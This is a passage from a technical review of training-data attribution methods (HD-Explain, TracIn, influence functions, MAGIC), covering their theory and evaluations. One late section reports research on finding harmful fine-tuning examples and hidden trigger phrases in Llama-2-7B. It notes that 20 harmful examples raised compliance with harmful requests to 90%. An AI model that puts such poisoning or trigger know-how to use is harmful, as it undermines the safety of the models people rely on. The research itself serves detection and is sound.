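Nearly all of $s_a\cdot s_b$ here comes from the log-probability of class 2, even though neither the query nor its three best matches belong to that class. For the example at $x=1$, class 2 contributes 2.79 of the 2.87. This happens because unlikely classes have large negative log-probabilities, and multiplying two of these gives a large positive number.

With three or more classes, this can give more weight to certainty than to agreement. The earlier query has probabilities of 0.9 for frog, 0.06 for cat and 0.04 for deer. The table gives the dot product of its predictions with those of three training images, first with logarithms and then without.

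| Training image | Probabilities (frog, cat, deer) | With logarithms | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 12.0 | 0.65 |
| Cat | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 9.0 | 0.31 |
| Very certain cat | 0.001, 0.998, 0.001 | 23.0 | 0.06 |

With logarithms, the cat that the model classifies with high certainty matches the frog query better than the actual frog does, because the model is sure that neither the query nor the cat is a deer. The derivation of the score vector requires the logarithms, but the same appendix writes this part without them and describes it as the similarity of the two predictions. That description fits the last column much better.

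The input gradients offset some of this, since they point in different directions for different classes. But an example's input gradient shrinks towards zero as the model's confidence in the label approaches 100%, while the example's log-probabilities keep growing. HD-Explain can therefore favour training examples that the model fits with very high confidence, whereas TracIn favours those with a high loss.

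### Does the derivation hold?

Sarvmaili and colleagues acknowledge that they relax the theory, and they defend the relaxations only for explaining predictions. They note that rigorous versions exist but take more computation.

One of these relaxations is the uniform distribution over the training images. These images are separate points, so the distribution has no density to differentiate. A constant density over all possible images has a derivative of zero, but it violates the boundary condition that Stein's identity requires. For example, with a uniform density between 0 and 1, the score function is zero, and with $\varphi(x)=x$ the average in Stein's identity is 1 instead of 0. Real photographs are also far from evenly spread over all possible images.

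Continuous labels cause a similar problem. The expression $y\cdot\log f(x)$ is defined for any vector $y$, but it grows without limit as the entries of $y$ become more negative. The corresponding density has an infinite integral, so it cannot be normalized into a probability distribution.

Sarvmaili and colleagues also argue that training minimises the discrepancy between the model and its training data, and that the Stein kernel therefore reflects a connection between them. Maximising the likelihood minimises a different measure of mismatch, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. To connect the two measures, they cite *Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu and Wang, 2016), which proves that the KL divergence falls at a rate equal to the squared Stein discrepancy. But in that theorem the distribution $p$ stays fixed while the sample points move towards it, whereas in training the data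 stay fixed and the model changes.

The best model can differ between the two measures. Suppose half the data equal 1 and half equal −1, and the model is a normal distribution with mean 0 and an adjustable variance $v$. Maximum likelihood gives $v=1$. With the single test function $\varphi(x)=x^3$, the violation is $3-1/v$, which is zero at $v=\frac13$. If the model can match the data exactly, both measures reach zero at the same parameter values, but a classifier that doesn't model the distribution of its inputs can't match the data exactly. Sarvmaili and colleagues do show, on a two-dimensional toy dataset, that altering the training data raises the discrepancy.

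Even if training did minimise the discrepancy, a high value of $\kappa(a,b)$ would not necessarily mean that $b$ supports the prediction for $a$. The squared discrepancy is the average of $\kappa$ over pairs of training examples, so a pair with a high value increases the discrepancy. A better justification for using $\kappa$ is that Liu and colleagues prove it is a kernel. It equals the dot product of two lists of features, each computed from one example and the model's derivatives at that example. This makes $\kappa$ a valid measure of similarity that depends on the model, but experiments are needed to show whether it picks useful examples.

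### HD-Explain*

Because HD-Explain* works on the last-hidden-layer representation $h$, it doesn't depend on raw pixels, but it ignores how the earlier layers produced the representation. It also removes the backward pass, because the derivative of the label's log-probability with respect to $h$ has a simple form:

$$\nabla_h\log f_y=-W^\top g .$$

Here $g$ is again the output gradient. The 512 activations, the ten log-probabilities and the label determine the whole score vector, so HD-Explain* can use the same amount of storage as last-layer TracIn.

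HD-Explain* also resembles last-layer TracIn in how it combines output gradients with representations. With output gradients $g_a$ and $g_b$, the derivative part of $s_a\cdot s_b$ is $g_a^\top WW^\top g_b$. With a linear kernel, HD-Explain* multiplies this by the similarity of the representations, plus 1 if the labels match. Last-layer TracIn multiplies $g_a\cdot g_b$ by the similarity of the representations plus 1. If the class weight vectors had the same length and were at right angles to each other, the two products of output gradients would be proportional. The remaining differences are HD-Explain*'s log-probabilities and its fixed bonus for each training example.

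### An example weight times a kernel

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, show that many explainers share one form. The score of training example $i$ for a query $x_t$ is

$$\alpha_i\,K(x_i,x_t).$$

The weight $\alpha_i$ describes the training example's general importance and is the same for every query. The kernel $K$ measures the similarity between the training example and the query.

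This form follows from five conditions. The score must change continuously with the query. If one training example has no effect on another, the second must have no effect on the first. For any cycle of training examples, multiplying the scores along it must give the same result in both directions. A technical condition makes the similarity a proper kernel. Finally, an example that has no effect on its own prediction must have no effect on any other. The last condition is open to dispute because it builds in the zero scores for perfectly fitted examples that *Integrated Influence* criticises.

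For TracIn, the kernel is the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), which compares the gradients of the model's output with respect to its parameters. For a model with a single output $f$,

$$K_{\mathrm{NTK}}(x,x')=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta}\cdot\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta}.$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is $\partial L/\partial f$ multiplied by the gradient of the output. The effect of a small training step on the query's output is therefore $-\partial L/\partial f$ times the NTK, where $\partial L/\partial f$ depends only on the training example. TracInCP adds up such products over the checkpoints, with a different weight and kernel at each one, so Tsai and colleagues treat it as an extension of this form. The table adds nearest neighbours and HD-Explain to their scheme.

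| Explainer | Example weight | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 1 | Cosine similarity of representations |
| Representer points | $-\partial L/\partial f$ for the retrained layer, divided by $2\lambda n$ | Dot product of last-hidden-layer representations |
| Last-checkpoint TracIn | $-\partial L/\partial f$ | NTK |
| Influence functions | $-\partial L/\partial f$ | NTK with the inverse Hessian between the two gradients |
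| HD-Explain | 1 | Stein kernel |

HD-Explain fits only loosely because it violates the continuity condition. Its kernel includes the query's predicted label, so the score jumps when a small change to the query flips the prediction.

For the last layer alone, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the representation itself, so the NTK becomes $h\cdot h'$, the kernel of representer points. The formula for last-layer TracIn is then much like the one for representer points, which involves no parameter shift. The two methods differ mainly in how they interpret the result. TracIn's product approximates the effect of a training step, while a representer value is one term in the output of a retrained layer.

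The weight decides how much an example's loss counts. In the earlier comparison of two frogs, the odd one got a far higher last-layer TracIn score than the typical one because of its high loss. Cosine similarity of gradients removes this advantage. For a linear layer without biases, Hanawa and colleagues show that it splits into two factors:

$$\cos(g,g')\,\cos(h,h').$$

The first factor is 0.99 for one frog and 1.00 for the other, because both output gradients point in almost the same direction as the query's. The ranking then depends on the representations, and if these have similar lengths, the typical frog comes first.

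## Which kind retrieved better examples when they were compared directly?

Sarvmaili and colleagues slightly altered images and compared how often HD-Explain, influence functions, last-checkpoint TracIn and representer points retrieved the originals. HD-Explain did so far more often than the others, but parameter shifts were not the only difference in the comparison.

The experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on each of four datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN (street photographs of house-number digits), 20,000 microscope images of ovarian cancer tissue, and 7,023 MRI brain scans. One set of queries consisted of images with added random noise, scaled to 1% of the standard deviation of the pixel values, and the other of images flipped left to right. The three older methods and HD-Explain* used only the last layer, while HD-Explain used the whole network.

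### Hit rates and run times

When noise was added, influence functions, TracIn and representer points retrieved the original for at most 10% of the queries, while HD-Explain and HD-Explain* retrieved it for more than 80%.

Flipping lowered HD-Explain's hit rate because a mirrored image no longer matches the original pixel by pixel. The other methods, including HD-Explain*, were less affected. The training data included randomly flipped images, so the networks had probably learned to give an image and its mirror image similar representations. Sarvmaili and colleagues assume that flipping preserves an image's meaning, which is doubtful for SVHN, where a mirrored 3 is no longer a digit.

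The inverse multiquadric (IMQ) kernel, usually written $1/\sqrt{c^2+\lVert a-b\rVert^2}$, had higher hit rates than the default RBF kernel, especially on flipped images. Its value falls much more slowly with distance, so a mirrored image far from its original can still get a useful score. At a squared distance of 20, the IMQ kernel with $c=1$ is 0.22, while the RBF kernel with $\gamma=\frac12$ is 0.00005. The linear kernel had the lowest hit rates of the three, but it was the fastest and still beat the older methods.

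Sarvmaili and colleagues acknowledge that HD-Explain tends to retrieve images that share the query's colours, background and object position. When they lowered the cut-off to include weaker matches, some of these belonged to other classes, and the model was less confident about them. The paper recommends HD-Explain* to users who want retrieval to depend less on pixels.

Representer points took the least time, followed by HD-Explain* and then last-layer TracIn. Influence functions were the slowest. The whole-network HD-Explain was faster than influence functions on every dataset, but faster than last-layer TracIn only on CIFAR-10. Sarvmaili and colleagues say representer points are fast because they don't need automatic differentiation. Last-layer TracIn doesn't need it either, so a different implementation could have changed the order.

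### Coverage

A second measure, *coverage*, shows how often an explainer repeats itself. If $e_i$ is the set of $k$ examples chosen for query $i$, then over $n$ queries

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\lvert e_1\cup e_2\cup\dots\cup e_n\rvert}{n\times k}.$$

If 1,000 queries get three examples each and only 600 different images appear, coverage is 20%. Coverage was 10–50% for the older methods and substantially higher for HD-Explain. The older methods tended to retrieve the same images for all queries with the same predicted class. On SVHN, representer points gave identical lists for two different queries. For the brain scans, HD-Explain's examples matched the query scan's orientation, but no medical expert judged whether they were useful.

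Repetitive lists are a weakness in an explanation of one prediction, but high coverage doesn't show that the examples are good. An explainer that picked three images at random from the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 for each query would have coverage of about 97% over 1,000 queries. Coverage also depends on the number of queries, so figures are comparable only between query sets of the same size. Over 300,000 queries with one example each, coverage on CIFAR-10 could not exceed 17%.

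Nematov and colleagues measured something similar for their classifier of dogs and fish. With two examples per explanation, the value was 0.10 for influence functions, 0.21 for datamodels and 0.37 for relative influence. On their spam filter, however, relative influence did much worse than ordinary influence functions at finding the messages behind the planted rules.

### Mislabelled images

Sarvmaili and colleagues also changed the labels of 100 random CIFAR-10 training images and tried to find them by ranking images by each one's Stein kernel value with itself, $\kappa(a,a)$. They repeated this 30 times. HD-Explain was poor at finding the wrong labels, while HD-Explain* did better than influence functions and representer points. The comparison in the conference version left out TracIn, although finding wrong labels was the main test in TracIn's original paper. Sarvmaili and colleagues call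 this use a side benefit and don't claim it is practical.

The formula suggests a reason for the difference. With the RBF kernel, the distance between an image and itself is zero, so

$$\kappa(a,a)=\lVert\nabla_x\log f(x)_y\rVert^2+\sum_c\big(\log f(x)_c\big)^2+\text{constant}.$$

The sum over classes doesn't depend on the label. It is 95 for an image with predicted probabilities of 0.001, 0.998 and 0.001, and 7 for one with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Only the first term can reveal a wrong label, and the sum can hide it. In HD-Explain*, the first term is $\lVert W^\top g\rVert^2$, which is close to zero when the model gives the labeled class a probability near 1 and large when it gives another class a probability near 1. In pixel space, the gradient has passed back through the whole network, so its length also depends on many other features of the image.

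### Why the older methods missed the originals

HD-Explain* was also restricted to the last layer and still found over 80% of the originals. The last hidden layer therefore contains enough information to identify them, and the restriction alone doesn't explain the gap in hit rates. Gradients from the whole network might have helped influence functions and TracIn, but the experiment didn't test this.

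The dot product is a more likely cause. If the earlier frog query, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, is a noisy copy of a training image, the original has almost the same output gradient as the query, and the dot product of the two gradients is 0.015. With an activation factor of 60, last-layer TracIn gives the original a score of 0.91. The odd frog from the earlier comparison, which the model fits badly, scored 2.76 for the same query. TracIn therefore ranks it above the original, even though its activations match the query's only a third as well. When a network fits its training set well, most originals have tiny gradients, so they rank below a few high-loss images.

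Influence functions have the same weakness, since they are dot products of rescaled gradients. Dividing by the gradients' lengths would remove this weakness. The cosine similarity between the original's gradient and the query's is almost 1, so a cosine version of TracIn would probably have found most of the originals.

HD-Explain with a linear kernel complicates this account because it also uses unnormalised dot products, yet it beat the older methods. Its vectors include the pixels and the input gradients, which probably differ more between two images of the same class than last-layer activations do. So the choice of information to compare seems to matter as well as the method of comparison.

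A plain nearest-neighbour search might have matched HD-Explain on the noisy queries. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so if the noise has a standard deviation of $0.01\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is that of the pixel values, the query lies about $0.55\sigma$ from its original. Two randomly chosen images lie about $78\sigma$ apart, or 140 times as far. A search on raw pixels, without any network, should therefore find nearly every original. Sarvmaili and colleagues displayed images chosen by plain RBF similarity when they studied HD-Explain's limitations, but they didn't report a hit rate for it. The test could also be repeated with an untrained network. If HD-Explain still found the originals, its hit rate would be weak evidence of what the model had learned.

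They excluded relative influence and RPS-LJE because they saw no fundamental improvement over the older methods. But relative influence was designed to suppress the high-loss examples that probably caused many of the misses. They excluded TRAK and datamodels because these explain a family of models rather than one trained model, and because they rely on retraining or approximations. HD-Explain also relies on approximations, such as treating labels as continuous, so using approximations is a weak reason by itself to exclude a method.

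A high hit rate also shows only that a method finds similar images, not that those images affected the prediction.

Sarvmaili and colleagues presented the paper at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. No independent group appears to have published a replication. Anyone repeating the experiments from the text would have to choose how to compute the score vector, because the formula in the conference version uses log-probabilities but the pseudocode uses plain probabilities. The choice can change the ranking, as the earlier example of the very certain cat showed.

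### Three minimal tests

In 2020, Hanawa and colleagues tested several of the scores that the HD-Explain comparison later left out. They used six datasets of images, text and tables, with models ranging from logistic regression to MobileNetV2, an image network with 2.2 million parameters. For each model, they ranked the training examples for 500 queries and repeated the procedure ten times. Unlike Sarvmaili and colleagues, they used gradients from the whole network.

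The model randomization test compares rankings from a trained and an untrained network. The gradient-based scores had average correlations between −0.08 and 0.06. Scores that used all the hidden layers had correlations of nearly 0.8 on MNIST, which means that much of their ranking came from the input and the network's structure. The pass mark was lenient, since distance in the last hidden layer passed despite a correlation of 0.62 on one dataset. Passing the test doesn't show that an explanation is good, because a random ranking would also pass.

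The other two tests check whether an explanation would seem reasonable to a user. In the *identical class test*, the top training example must have the same label as the model's prediction. Hanawa and colleagues argue that people lose trust in a model if it seems to classify an image as a cat because of a similar image of a dog.

The *identical subclass test* is harder. The researchers randomly merged a dataset's classes into two large ones and trained a model to tell those apart. If one large class contains cats, frogs and trucks, the top example for a cat must be another cat to pass, although the model never saw the label "cat". This test used only queries the model had classified correctly.

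The table gives average success rates across the datasets and models.

| Score | Depends on training? | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw pixels | No | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | Yes | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Cosine similarity in the last hidden layer | Yes | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Influence functions | Yes | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Relative influence | Yes | 0.78 | 0.66 |
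| Gradient dot product (last-checkpoint TracIn) | Yes | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | Yes | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Cosine similarity of gradients did best on both tests. Like TracIn, it compares gradients with respect to the parameters, so methods that use these gradients can retrieve good examples. But because cosine similarity divides by the gradients' lengths, its score measures whether two examples move the parameters in the same direction, and no longer estimates how much one training step would change the query's loss.

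Hanawa and colleagues traced the failures to training examples with very long gradients. On CIFAR-10, influence functions and the dot product repeatedly retrieved a few such images, often regardless of class. With MobileNetV2, normalising the gradients raised the success rate on the identical class test from 0.26 to 0.99.

Normalising didn't always make influence functions work well. With a small convolutional network, it raised their success rate from 0.09 to 0.82 on MNIST, but only from 0.10 to 0.12 on CIFAR-10. Long gradients therefore can't be the main cause of the failure on CIFAR-10. The inverse Hessian may be partly responsible, since gradients used without it did well on the same network, whether or not they were normalised.

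Distances in the last hidden layer were much better than raw pixels at finding the right class but no better at finding the right subclass, which shows that the layer loses detail needed to tell subclasses apart. HD-Explain*'s high hit rate doesn't contradict this, because recognising a near-copy of an image is easier than finding a different image of the same kind of animal.

### The objection to matching labels

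The gradient cosine did well on the identical class test partly because it uses labels. For a linear model, it is the product of two factors, one of which is the cosine of the output gradients. This factor is never negative when the labels match but can be negative when they differ, and in a two-class model it is exactly 1 or −1. Distances between representations don't use the training labels, so they lack this advantage. The output gradients alone did no better than chance on the subclass test, so the gradient cosine's lead there must come from the rest of the gradient.

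Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Sample Based Explanation Methods for NLP* that tests of this kind oversimplify by assuming that the explanation and the query should have the same label. In the HD-Explain paper, for example, the model predicted "cat" for a bird, and HD-Explain's examples included a deer. A deer at the top of the list would fail Hanawa and colleagues' test. Sarvmaili and colleagues see the deer as a useful warning that the prediction may be wrong. However, they also found that HD-Explain can choose examples from other classes when the model is right but not confident, so some of these warnings would be false alarms.

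For text, Zhang and colleagues propose measuring *semantic agreement* instead. They represent a phrase by the change in a BERT-type model's representation of the whole text when the phrase is masked. Semantic agreement is the average cosine similarity between the important phrase in the query and those in the top training examples. This measure doesn't rely on labels, but it favours explainers that compare representations. A nearest-neighbour search on the same phrase representations would get the highest possible score by construction, whether or not the training examples it found had affected the prediction.

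The gradient cosine also loses its advantage when self-influence is used to find wrong labels. The length of the gradient helps reveal a wrong label, although it makes explanations of single predictions worse, and the cosine discards it. The cosine of any gradient with itself is 1, so every training example gets the same score. *dattri* (2024), a paper on a software library for data attribution, points out that the method is then no better than guessing.

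### Do influence functions and TracIn really agree?

Sarvmaili and colleagues found that influence functions and TracIn chose nearly identical images, which they attribute to both methods' use of parameter shifts. But both methods also used the same last-layer gradients from the same final model, so only the inverse Hessian in influence functions could make their rankings differ. The similar results therefore suggest that the inverse Hessian hardly changed the top-ranked images for the few queries shown.

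This could happen if a few images with very long gradients dominated both lists. Heavy damping also makes the influence function behave like a dot product, and stopping an iterative solver early can do the same.

Hanawa and colleagues' results show that influence functions and the gradient dot product don't agree in general. With logistic regression on CIFAR-10, the top example had the predicted class for 9% of queries with influence functions and for practically all queries with the gradient dot product, so the two methods must have chosen different top examples for at least about 91% of queries. Logistic regression closely resembles the last-layer setting, in which the earlier layers stay fixed. On a dataset of questions sorted by type, the logistic regression figures were much closer, at 86% and 100%, so how often the two methods agree depends on the data.

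## Do the selected examples change the prediction when the model is retrained?

Calling a training example influential implies that the prediction would have been different if the model had been trained without that example. The direct way to check this is to retrain the model without the example and compare the predictions.

### Why one deletion is hard to measure

Two training runs on identical data give different predictions because the starting parameters and the order of the batches are random. Suppose that the loss on a query varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that removing one example raises the loss by 0.001 on average. With $R$ runs on each version of the dataset, the difference between the two average losses has a standard deviation of $0.05\sqrt{2/R}$. Reducing this to 0.0005, half the effect, takes 20,000 runs on each version. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the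 general rule that estimating the effect of one deletion to within a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes a number of models proportional to $1/\sigma^2$.

Removing many examples at once gives a much stronger signal than removing one. If the effects of single examples are additive, the variance of a query's loss across random halves of a dataset is about $n/4$ times the variance across single deletions, or 12,500 times for CIFAR-10. Vary and colleagues removed subsets of CIFAR-10 and measured a noise-to-signal ratio of 3.43. If the same ratio held for random halves, the ratio for single deletions would be about 43,000. With one run per deletion, even a perfect explainer would then reach a correlation of only 0.005. A leave-one-out correlation near zero, such as Ma and Nyarko's 0.022, is therefore weak evidence about the explainer's quality. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled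 Differentiation* (2024) likewise reports that the linear datamodeling score (LDS) fell sharply when each subset left out only one example.

The noise is smaller in some settings. Vary and colleagues estimate ratios of 0.19 for BERT on QNLI and 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They also show how to correct for the noise by estimating the variance it causes, which takes only two runs per subset, and subtracting it. The corrected LDS matches the LDS computed from five runs per subset, with two to five times fewer retrainings.

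Another remedy is to use the same random seed for the runs being compared. In their work on LoRIF, Li and colleagues ran a test with only 1,024 training texts and chose 50 of them for deletion before computing any scores. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on all the texts and 50 models that each lacked one text, which took 2,550 training runs even at this small scale. Runs with the same seed shared their starting parameters and batches, except that the batch missing the deleted text had seven texts instead of eight.

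Averaging over training runs can hide an example's effect on how much predictions vary between runs. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more. That point would seem unimportant in a test that measures only the average.

The size of an effect also depends on what one compares it with. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) describes retraining a language model without 1% of its training blocks at four stages of learning mathematics. From the first stage to the last, the typical change in loss shrank by a factor of 44, but the loss itself fell by a factor of about 600. As a share of the loss, the change therefore grew from 0.08% to about 1%.

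### Near-duplicates

Deleting one of several near-duplicates, like the twenty brown frogs earlier, has little effect because it removes only the information that the other examples don't contain, which Yang and colleagues call unique information. Suppose the loss on a query is 0.10 with two such photographs in the training set, 0.12 with either one alone and 1.00 with neither. Deleting one raises the loss by 0.02, but deleting both raises it by 0.90, more than 20 times the sum of the two separate effects.

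*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) reports that deleting a single training record made less difference to a language model when the record had near-duplicates in the training set. Such records had an average self-influence of 0.495, compared with 1.410 for unique records. Yet the model had memorised them better and reproduced them more closely, with an average BLEU score (a measure of overlap between two texts) of 0.363, compared with 0.070 for unique records.

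Adding up individual scores can also overestimate a group's influence. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that two near-duplicates can each look highly influential, even though adding both to the training set has about the same effect as adding one. Its method adds a term for each pair of examples. On six combinations of dataset and model, its rankings of groups matched the results of retraining better than those of earlier influence methods.

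The natural test of an explanation that shows ten examples is to delete all ten together. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that this test also differs from the LDS in how much one wildly wrong score matters. Such a score can spoil an LDS, which adds up the scores of every example in a subset, but it affects a test of the top ten only if it puts the wrong example among them.

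### The fragility debate

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) raised early doubts about influence functions for deep networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. Like Koh and Liang, they measured the effect of deleting an example by continuing training from the finished parameters. Their first network classified flowers from a few measurements and had one hidden layer of five units, which made it small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between scores and measured effects was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 when it didn't. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

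They then turned to larger networks for images. The table gives the rank correlation for the test image with the highest loss.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
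| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The scores were generally worse for deeper networks. Weight decay helped on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 two of the four networks did better without it. Each figure comes from one test image and the 40 training images with the highest scores, so the details are uncertain. For the small convolutional network, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

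On ImageNet, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15, but the measured effects were themselves unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained for two more epochs without removing any images, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million. They suggested removing groups of images instead.

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined both the scores from these experiments and the procedures for validating them. Bae and colleagues had already traced most of the mismatch between influence scores and retraining to the fact that the two estimate different quantities. A low correlation in these early tests is therefore weak evidence that the formula was computed badly, but it is still a reason not to read the score as the result of retraining.

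### Single predictions with the randomness fixed

Recent work shows that the effect of removing training data on a single prediction can be highly predictable. The method MAGIC fixes the starting parameters and the order of the batches, then estimates how that particular run would have ended with different data. It differentiates the query's loss backwards through every training step, which gives the exact derivative of the loss with respect to each training example's weight.

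Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, compared MAGIC's predictions with the results from 300 models retrained with the same randomness. For a ResNet-9's outputs on individual CIFAR-10 test images, the LDS was 0.91 after removing a random 1% of the training data and 0.78 after removing 5%. For individual next-word predictions by a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages, it was above 0.99 at both removal levels. The CIFAR-10 score probably dropped because the straight-line approximation gets worse as more data is removed.

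These figures apply to one training run, and another seed could make different examples influential. MAGIC also needs a complete record of training and, for every query, a computation that takes about as long as training. Chen and colleagues tried to save time by combining queries. With 50 such computations for 500 queries, their best method reached an LDS of 0.34 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.91 when each query had its own computation.

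For methods that work from saved copies of the model, the most direct evidence on single predictions still comes from the small deletion tests in TracIn-WE and DABGO.

### A controlled test on pretraining data

Pretraining data is usually too large and varied for anyone to know which passages a model learned something from. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues addressed this by using properties that already occurred in the text, without inserting any of their own. They removed every sentence they could find with a given property, then trained one model on the full text and another on the remaining text. They kept only the test questions that the first model answered correctly and the second didn't, and checked whether influence scores for those questions identified the removed sentences.

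Four of the properties were grammatical:

- "there" with a quantifier ("There are few cars", but not "There are all cars");
- reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself", but not "herself");
- word order in questions ("Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?");
- words such as "anymore" that need a negation.

The other properties were facts, such as which city is a country's capital. The models were GPT-2-style and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens.

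The filtering worked better for grammar than for facts. In the largest model, it reduced accuracy on the negation words from 86% to 54% and on question word order from 59% to 45%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy on "there" stayed above chance, probably because the filter missed some sentences. For facts, accuracy fell by only three to four percentage points. That left 52 facts in one corpus and 261 in another that only the full model had learned.

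Sindlinger and colleagues compared K-FAC with two other approximations. GradSim ignores curvature, as last-checkpoint TracIn does, and TrackStar estimates it from compressed gradients. All three divide by the gradients' lengths. To isolate the property, the researchers ranked each sentence by its influence on the correct version of a test sentence minus its influence on the incorrect version.

With the best approximation, up to 86% of the top ten sentences for "there" had the property. The figure was up to 51% for both question word order and negation words, 30% for reflexives, and 35% for facts. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was the weakest overall. BM25 found reflexives perfectly and matched the best approximation on question word order, but did worse on the rest. The comparison on facts was unfair to BM25, because subtracting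 the incorrect version leaves it with little more than the name of the answer to search for.

Many of the other sentences in the top ten were more loosely related to the query. For instance, a sentence about a boy who hurt his knee can support "The boy hurt himself". For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two relevant names, and 19% mentioned both. Short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22%. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to dividing by gradient length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

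The retraining shows that the model learned the property from the removed sentences as a group. It doesn't test the sentences that the scores selected, so an apparent miss among them may have mattered too. There is some evidence that such misses matter. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues (2026) on 15 grammatical phenomena. Removing the most influential sentences that the grammatical filters had not matched lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. Both results concern a property shared by many test sentences, not the cause of one particular answer. Sindlinger and colleagues also used only one training seed and scored a sample of five million base sentences.

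### Do influence functions work on large language models?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), a different group from the developers of LoRIF, reported a much more negative result in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on small datasets and set three tasks: finding harmful examples among harmless ones, finding examples of the same class as the query, and finding examples with the same hidden trigger phrase. They compared three gradient-based scores (the plain dot product, DataInf, and influence functions with LiSSA, an iterative solver) with RepSim, which ranks examples by the similarity of their representations.

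For Llama-2-7B, the table gives the percentage of cases in which each method identified the example expected to be most influential.

| Task | Dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data (20 of 250 examples) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotion of a sentence | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Sentence transformations | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic problems | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
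| One trigger phrase | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
| Five trigger phrases | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

RepSim's advantage was smaller further down the list. When 20 of the 250 examples were harmful, RepSim's accuracy on Mistral-7B was 96%, but its top 20 contained only 16% of the harmful examples.

These scores measure retrieval, but fine-tuning confirmed that the harmful examples mattered as a group. After fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, Llama-2-7B complied with 0.5% of harmful requests. Adding the 20 harmful examples raised that to 90%. Li and colleagues also tested the selections by retraining. They combined each method's top examples for all the validation queries into a smaller dataset and fine-tuned a new model on it. RepSim's selections gave higher accuracy on the emotion and sentence-transformation tasks. On arithmetic, every method's selection worked about as well as the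 full dataset. The test measured accuracy on a whole task, so it doesn't show which examples caused a given answer. If the gradient methods kept choosing the same few examples, their datasets would also have been less varied.

Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failures, one of which is error in the inverse Hessian. They argue that in a large model the Hessian has low rank, so the damped inverse is close to $I/\lambda$ and the influence function reduces to a dot product. The nearly identical results for LiSSA and the dot product are consistent with this. But low rank alone doesn't imply that reduction, because the damped inverse equals $I/\lambda$ only in flat directions, and training gradients tend to lie in the steep ones. In a direction with a curvature of 10 and damping of 0.1, the correct weight on the gradient is about 0.1, while $1/\lambda$ is 10.

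Their second reason is that nobody knows when fine-tuning has converged. As training went on, the accuracy of the gradient-based scores was low and unstable, while RepSim's stayed high.

The third reason, which they consider the most fundamental, is that a change in parameters need not reflect a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and fine-tuning on harmful data both moved the parameters by a distance of 0.13, but only the harmful data changed the model's safety. This is a weak argument against influence functions, because the formula multiplies each example's parameter shift by the query's gradient, so two shifts of equal length can get very different scores if they point in different directions.

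### The reply about layers and averaging

Vitel and Chhabra respond that Li and colleagues used the default settings, which average the scores over all layers. In Vitel and Chhabra's filtering experiments, some groups of layers and ways of combining scores did much better than that default. Part of the failure therefore probably came from how Li and colleagues applied the methods. We can't tell how much, because Vitel and Chhabra searched for flipped labels in other datasets and compared gradient-based scores only with each other. Nobody has shown that a better choice of layers would close a gap as wide as 0.3% to 97.7%.

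Dividing by the gradients' lengths may matter as much. In Kachler and colleagues' search for toxic conversations, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.659 for LESS, which uses cosine similarity, 0.404 for RepSim, and 0.152 for DataInf. On a second task, finding the training texts that express a given fact, LESS and DataInf both placed more of the right texts in the top 50 than RepSim did. The ranking of gradient and representation methods therefore depends on the data and on the version of the gradient score. Li and colleagues' experiments did not include a cosine version.

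### Concept Influence and broad behaviours

Kowal and colleagues changed what the score is about. An influence function estimates the effect of a training example on the loss for the query's exact words. Concept Influence replaces that loss with a direction $v$ in the activations of one layer, chosen because it tracks a trait such as "evil" or sycophancy. The product $v\cdot a_\ell(x_t)$ measures how strongly the trait is present when the model processes the query $x_t$. Giving a training example $z$ more weight changes this quantity in proportion to

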